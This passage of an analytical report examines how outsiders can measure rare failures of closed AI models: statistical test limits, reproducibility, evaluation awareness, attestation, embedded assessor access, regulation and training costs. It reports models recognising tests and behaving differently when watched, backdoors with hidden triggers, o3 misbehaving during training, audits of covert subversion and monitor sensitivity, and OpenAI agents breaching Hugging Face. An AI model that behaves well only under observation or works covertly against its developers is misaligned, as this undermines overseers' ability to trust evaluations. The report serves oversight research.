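### Why these tests miss rare changes

Suppose the service in the colour example behaves exactly like the reference model, except that it answers "green" once in a million times. Then *D* is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to measure.

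A better measure of distance would not help much, because the service's answers look just like the original model's unless a changed answer turns up in the sample. With 250 answers, the chance of that is at most 0.025%, so any test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a power of at most 5.025%. The tester would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing even one changed answer. If the original model also failed occasionally, the tester would have to compare two small rates, which takes far more queries.

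The measure used by Gao and colleagues can also miss common differences, because it compares answers position by position. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another answers "yes no" half the time and "no yes" the other half. *D* is zero, although the two models never give the same answer.

Retraining a model often changes its common answers as well as the ones it was meant to change. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, the test usually detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. But detecting a change in common answers doesn't show what happened to rare ones. A filter rule that seldom applies, or a backdoor with a secret trigger, could leave the common answers unchanged.

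### Repeating a study

A second team that repeats a study may get different answers even if the provider has changed nothing. Random sampling is the most obvious reason, but Michaelov and colleagues note that closed services don't offer fully deterministic output even when users control the decoding settings. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. With four-digit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. A busy server may add numbers in a different order for each request. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

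Rare failures are hard to reproduce because a second test run as long as the first can easily contain none. Testers therefore can't conclude from a clean second run that the earlier report was wrong or that the provider fixed the problem. The service might also change before they have run enough tests to decide.

Eventually the provider retires the model. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a well-known study that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

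They conclude that closed models are suitable for only some kinds of research. Closed models can provide existence proofs and solutions that others can check, such as mathematical proofs. Studies of how chatbots affect people should generally use the products people have. But a failure rate measured on a closed model applies reliably only to the runs that produced it, and differences between two closed models may come from their filters or system prompts. They therefore advise researchers to use open-weight models where possible, and reviewers to reject papers that don't justify using a closed one.

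This advice is sound for research into why a model behaves as it does. It is less convincing for safety testing, which often needs to cover the complete product. Like an opinion poll, a failure rate for a popular service is useful if it carries a date and nobody treats it as permanent. Michaelov and colleagues are also too optimistic in suggesting that companies hosting open-weight models solve the versioning problem, since more than a third of the endpoints in the 2024 audit didn't match the published weights. To be sure of the version, analysts have to run the weights on a system they control.

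### Evaluation awareness as a measurement error

Even if the tester has exactly the same system as the public, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, never fails in those, and fails at its usual rate *R* in the others. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) · R.

If the model recognises half the tests, the measured failure rate is half the true one, and if it recognises 99%, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one. The error is larger if the prompts most likely to cause failures are also the easiest to recognise as tests. Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate, because a model may take a harmful action it would otherwise avoid if it believes that nothing is real.

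Researchers estimate *a* in three main ways. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. If they have access to the model's activations, they can train a probe to detect that recognition. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

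These scores depend on the questions researchers ask and the transcripts they show. Some scores were up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model. All the models that judged transcripts rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to the last nine messages didn't remove this effect, which is a concern for tests that replay old conversations with a new model. Li and colleagues also had to assume that models answer honestly.

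The table shows how often the reasoning of recent OpenAI models referred to being tested, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, supplied the last three figures.

| Model | Setting | Share with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Real coding tasks inside OpenAI | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulations of those tasks | 2.8% |
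| GPT-6 Astra | Simulations of those tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Because of these rates and its short testing period, Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic also reports in its system cards that written awareness is significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness into words.

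### Does awareness change behaviour?

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff varied the remarks about testing in some open-weight models' reasoning by writing the opening of that reasoning themselves, and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the activations linked to awareness changed safety-related behaviour.

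A model that reasons about being tested doesn't always behave better. OpenAI ran alignment tests on its o3 model during part of its training, before any safety training. The share of samples with remarks about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, yet misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many of the tests. Reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader category, also occurred in real use, but in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT answers in one sample.

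Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that the company underestimates this awareness.

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, it had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so. In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, Astra often suspected that the situation wasn't real, and the institute says it is unclear how far this influenced the model's actions. The effect of such suspicion seems to vary between models and tests, so testers can't correct every failure rate by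 the same amount.

### What the remedies prove

Awareness would remain a problem even if everyone could identify the system exactly. The remedies below address only its identity.

| Remedy | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, dated version | The provider has promised to keep a model unchanged under that name | Changes to prompts, filters and serving software, and when the provider will retire the model |
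| Published change log | The provider has reported certain changes and their dates | Unreported changes, and the effect of reported ones |
| Signed record of which model ran | The holder of the provider's key made that statement, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the statement was true |
| Hardware attestation | Protected hardware ran a particular model and configuration | Whether the system is safe, and whether the hardware and set-up are trustworthy |

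An auditor can at least use a change log to decide when to test again. A signed record is stronger evidence in a later dispute because the provider can't rewrite it without being noticed, but a dishonest provider can sign a false one.

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the provider's word. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how it would work:

1. The provider loads the model and its configuration into a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine.
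2. The hardware signs a report that links a signing key to that exact software and configuration.
3. The environment uses the key to sign every answer.
4. An auditor or user checks the signature and compares the report with the one for the audited system, without seeing the weights.

This protects only people who check the signatures, and only against changes to components that the report covers. If a filter or router runs outside the protected environment, the provider can change it without affecting the report. The provider also has to cooperate and set up the system correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle, because commercial AI services don't yet have the key-management systems that attestation would require.

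A zero-knowledge proof could instead show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce such a proof for one prediction by a small image classifier, so this approach was far too slow for large language models at the time.

Attestation would be particularly useful for rare failures. An auditor could run three million tests once, and the result would hold for the same prompt distribution as long as the report stayed the same. But even a harmless software update produces a new report, and services may update their software often. Tests of model equality can't show that the rate of rare failures stayed the same after an update. The auditor would have to repeat the three million tests or find a specific reason why the update couldn't have increased the rate. Such a reason is easy to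 find if the provider has only added a filter that blocks answers, but much harder if it has compressed or retrained the model.

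## Who gets deeper access, and on what terms?

Only the developer of a closed model can provide its token probabilities, a version that stays fixed, or hardware that signs each answer. Outsiders who want more than answers to prompts therefore need an agreement with the developer, unless a law gives them access. Letting outsiders do particular things with a model without giving them its weights is usually called structured access.

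### Dropped projects and the research API

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access their work needed. Researchers had dropped some lines of work, including studies of behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get suitable models. Others couldn't explain their results because they knew too little about the model's design or training. The interviews show that access influenced which questions people chose, but they can't measure how much research the field lost.

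Ordinary sampling was enough for many tests of behaviour at the time, but Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would return token probabilities, keep old model versions available, allow fine-tuning and provide more information about each model and its training data. It would also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning, so that outsiders could study some causes of behaviour without training models themselves.

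The table compares this proposal with other arrangements that fall short of handing over the weights.

| Arrangement | What it adds to ordinary queries | Verification it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher programme | Usually free or cheaper queries | Larger random samples, and so tighter limits on a failure rate |
| Research API | Token probabilities, stable versions, related models | Forecasts based on token probabilities, repeat studies, controlled comparisons |
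| Fine-tuning interface | Further training on the developer's computers | Measuring abilities that a model may be hiding |
| Testing before release, by governments or private organisations | Unreleased models, sometimes with raw reasoning or fewer safeguards | Finding failures before the public does, separating the model's failures from those its filters catch |
| Secure on-site work | Internal records that the developer won't let out of the building | Investigating an incident, searching logs for rare failures |
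| Embedded assessors | Similar material for weeks or months, and conversations with staff | Checking the developer's own tests and its claims about training |

Even free queries can help testers. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed one cent per query.

A fine-tuning interface could also help with rare failures. In principle, it would let outsiders who don't have the weights do importance sampling with a trained copy, the method Yang and colleagues used. The developer would have to let them train the copy with their own objective, and would have to give them both models' probabilities for every token, including any hidden reasoning. Bucknall and Trager treat training with a custom objective as a separate permission, and ask at minimum for ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

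### What changed after 2023

A few organisations now see much more than the researchers in those interviews did. In 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and with private assessors, and that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

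One of those assessors was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Readers can't tell whether such an account would have been less favourable if OpenAI hadn't had to approve it.

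Assessors have begun to examine developers' evidence as well as their models. For a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement is useful because readers cannot tell from a redaction whether it hides a trade secret or a failure.

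These arrangements cover a handful of organisations. A university researcher without an agreement still has the public interface and any open-weight models that can substitute for the closed one.

### Why developers hold back

A developer that loses control of its weights can't recall them, and whoever has them can run the model without filters or train away its refusals. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that keeping models behind an interface limits the spread of harmful capabilities and gives governments time to prepare. Access without the weights also has risks, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and token probabilities can help a competitor train an imitation.

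Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. User conversations raise a separate problem, because users may not have agreed to let outsiders read them.

The trade-secret argument is the hardest to settle, because the same information may be valuable to competitors and relevant to risk. For example, if a rare failure became more common after a developer changed its training method, the method would be part of the explanation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions, citing a person familiar with past dealings.

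An assessor can work on site to examine sensitive material without taking a copy away. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also suggests encrypted analysis and secure sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For private conversations, the assessor could give the developer a grading program to run on the data and receive only the counts. The assessor would then need some assurance that the developer had run the program on the whole sample.

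Separating people can also reduce leaks. METR's embedded team works apart from its colleagues, including those on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may work for other companies too, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

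### Researchers without an agreement

For independent researchers, a more basic problem is that a careful safety test can look like an attack. Repeating harmful requests thousands of times, as Angell and colleagues did with models they ran themselves, would probably break a commercial provider's terms of use. The provider could close the researcher's account, and a researcher who got past a safeguard might also worry about anti-hacking law.

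The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. It normally comes with conditions, such as leaving users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws to the provider before publishing them. A safe harbour places little burden on the developer because it doesn't require any new access, so it wouldn't help someone whose method needs token probabilities or weights.

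The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in 2025, includes a promise of this kind. Signatories with the most capable models agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data, and must follow the company's published policy on disclosing flaws. The promise appears in a passage about evaluators who were given access by the company, so it may not cover a researcher who simply opens an account.

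Assessors with a contract also need protection, because the developer can end the relationship. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

### The September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Access to millions of records is of limited use when a team lacks the time to read them and a reliable tool to do it for them.

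On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise.

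METR published its own proposal in October. CNA reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That includes training code and the company's simulation tools. With these, an assessor could rerun a suspicious episode many times to estimate how often it leads to a failure, rather than relying on logs, which record only the failures that happened to occur.

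Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

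Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

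Gyges, writing a month before these terms appeared, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, lacked independence and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms partly answer the point about authority, since Anthropic gives up some control by not being able to veto a report. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. METR's access still comes from a contract, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

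### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
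| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one report, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

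Several of these tasks are directly relevant to rare failures. METR will be able to sample answers from checkpoints and study training records, so it can look for failures in a very large set of outputs that OpenAI has already paid to generate. However, the failure rate it finds will apply to the training tasks, and the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

Apollo will assess four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo could search every record of that use, it wouldn't have to extrapolate from a sample, but its conclusion would still depend on how sensitive the search was. If a monitor catches half of all attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 1 in 256 chance of missing all of them if there are eight, but could easily miss all of them if there are only one or two. Another of the four claims is that reasoning behind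 subversion would be detectable, which is partly a claim about that sensitivity.

Transluce's work concerns OpenAI's tests. It will have raw reasoning from a few models, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. If the tests for deception miss most of it, a low measured rate is weak evidence that the models rarely deceive, and an outsider who sees only the published rate cannot tell how much the tests miss.

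### What OpenAI promised and what it granted

OpenAI calls the arrangement deep access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its statement that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on each project's needs. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

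Altman had promised more than this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task in Amodei's description of the job.

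Assessors also differ in how freely they can talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with employees who contact it without the company's prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find what they have missed. This is especially important for rare failures, because an engineer may remember an odd episode that no test would turn up.

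OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally, which it calls attestation.

Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not how serious it was. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

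Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. The second restriction is severe, since the newest and most capable models are often used only internally at first. The full version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

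OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal at sensitive sites, but it also lets the company exclude people it doesn't want. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects to this control over people and information. So do three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who, according to thezvi, had helped with the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

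The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the September promise. But the pilots give outsiders evidence they could not have obtained through an API. Anthropic's terms also show that a developer can offer broader access and stronger publication rights without revealing its model architecture.

### Who pays the assessors

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR also declines compensation for its evaluations but has accepted access and free tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Refusing payment removes the simplest conflict of interest, but an assessor that needs a company's permission to do its main work still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

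Goodfire's position is more commercial. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work, which may be a good way to improve a model but is different from an independent audit.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that no assessor depended on one company for too long. They suggest each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

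They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be auditing the company. A fund would have broken that financial link. But a developer could still refuse access to an assessor the fund had chosen, so the fund would need the backing of a binding agreement or a law. The Institute for Security and Technology raises government-run assessments as an alternative, which could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

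### What the law requires

The EU has the clearest legal power of access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Article 92 gives independent researchers no right to demand access.

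The Code of Practice covers assessments that developers arrange. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test models with systemic risk. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it intends to meet both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

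Illinois lawmakers went further in SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. In May 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to CIO Dive. A company would find a yearly duty harder to abandon than a six-week pilot. But an auditor needs definite claims to check, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised and still not know how often the model fails.

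## How does the cost of training limit who can do this research?

An assessor with full access to a finished model may be able to measure how often it fails but not find out why. The direct way to test a suspected cause is to train another model that differs only in that respect. A single training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so hardly anyone can repeat one to answer a research question.

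### Questions that need another training run

Suppose a chatbot occasionally tells people to stop taking their medicine, and an analyst suspects that some forum posts in its training data are the cause. Searching the data can show only that the posts are there. Finding out whether they caused the failure requires training a second model without them.

Researchers also need another training run to find out whether the failure would recur under a different random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

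Some causal questions cost less to answer because they do not require repeating the whole training run. If the developer kept a checkpoint from before the last stage of training, an analyst can repeat only that stage with one change. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a stage shows whether a failure appeared during it, but not which part of the stage caused it. A fix is often a small amount of extra fine-tuning, so most of the cost of checking it comes from running the tests.

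A released model is a sample of one from its training procedure. If *n* separately trained models are all free of a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of training runs that would produce it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for clean tests. Ten clean models give a limit of 26%. One clean model gives a limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing, and more tests of that model wouldn't lower it.

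Differences between seeds also make models harder to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that the failure rates of identically trained models typically lie within a factor of about three of their average (a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude). About one pair of models in six would then differ at least tenfold by luck. A researcher who trained one model with the forum posts and one without, and saw a tenfold drop, could not be confident that the posts were responsible. The researcher would need about six models of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true tenfold effect, and more than 40 of each for a twofold effect.

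### What repeated runs have shown

The early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words rather than writing answers. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds, because it was unclear how much of the original's success came from its design and how much from its particular set of weights. The paper also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the trained models and the test examples to estimate how much a result depends on each.

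Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can look nearly identical on a standard test but perform very differently outside it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test set, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places.

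*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest public set of repeated training runs for models that generate text. It adds nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes ten seeds per size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were packed into training batches.

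Accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement on individual answers was not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5, which means two models pick the same answer about 62% of the time on a question with four equally popular options. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore get different questions wrong.

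Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average on some tasks, and both had sudden spikes in training loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes was an outlier. A researcher who had trained a single 410-million-parameter model would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier without knowing it.

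Scores for gender bias varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small and poorly made benchmarks explain this better than real differences between the models. The same doubt would apply to rare failures. If ten models each fail a handful of times in a million tests, much of the spread in their measured failure rates is sampling noise, and a researcher has to test each model far more heavily to measure the seed's effect.

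None of these studies measured how a one-in-a-million failure rate varies from seed to seed. Their results make large variation plausible, because the models agreed much less on particular answers or unusual inputs than on average accuracy. But results from small models answering multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about how often a large model will help with a weapon. In the largest seed study that van der Wal and colleagues mention, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

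### What a frontier run costs

Developers rarely publish their training costs, so outsiders reconstruct them from the number of chips and the length of the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge each run for the value its chips lose while they work on it. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. The approximate formula is

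cost per chip ≈ V · (H / 8,760) · 0.32,

where *V* is the chip's value when training starts, *H* is the number of hours it works, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A new $30,000 chip that works for three months adds about $2,400. The researchers then add the cost of servers, networking and electricity.

GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by this method, the most of any publicly announced model in the dataset. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The $40 million is the better measure of what the run used up, but a newcomer who can't rent a large enough cluster would need something closer to $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on the hardware's lost value.

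The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff. Counting company shares as pay, they estimated that staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. They also estimated that developing a model uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run alone.

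Costs have risen steeply since then. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the same researchers work, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, about twelve times its figure for GPT-4. It got the same median cost from two methods, one based on rental prices and the other on depreciation and electricity. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch derived from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement does not confirm that number.

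An undated Epoch AI page lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs may well exist by now, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If that rate has held since Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run in the same position relative to the trend would cost about $2.6 billion today. This figure is extrapolated from one uncertain estimate, so it indicates only the rough scale.

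The share spent on experiments now looks larger than the 2024 estimates implied. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' research computing budgets with the estimated cost of the final training runs of their released models.

| Company | Research computing budget | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
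| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The budgets for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they filed before going public. The shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier multiple of 1.2 to 4, because a company's research budget also covers basic research, synthetic data and models it never releases. The shares are also uncertain. More than a third of MiniMax's estimated training cost came from a single video model, which could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

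Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use of the company's models. The published breakdown doesn't show how much went on final training runs.

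A developer that trains a second copy of its own model already has the recipe, so it pays only for the final training run. An outsider would first have to rediscover the recipe, and that work accounts for most of the cost. A leaked or published recipe would therefore save an outsider more money than a discount on chips, but the final run alone would still be unaffordable.

### Ten seeds, small and large

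A model with a billion parameters is within reach of many laboratories. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size of the Pythia training set, require

6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations.

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing by the chip's speed and multiplying by the hourly price. The H800 chip can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They assume that training reaches 15–35% of that speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, the run takes about 2,000 chip-hours and costs about $4,000. Under their most and least favorable assumptions, the cost ranges from roughly $2,200 to $10,100.

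The first three rows of the table use the same middle assumptions. The second row uses the size and data from the seed study by Madaan and colleagues, and the last row uses Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

| Model | Chip-hours per run | One run | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
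| 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.3 million | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | $4.9 billion |

Training ten seeds at Grok 4's scale would cost about 120,000 times as much as training ten seeds of the small model, and more than four-fifths of what Anthropic is estimated to have spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Frontier developers could just about afford such an experiment, but they would have to give up most of their other research for months, and they would end up with ten versions of a model that would soon be out of date.

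Cheaper chips won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would still cost more than $1 million 15 years from now, unless better training methods reduced the computing it needs.

### What researchers outside the large companies have

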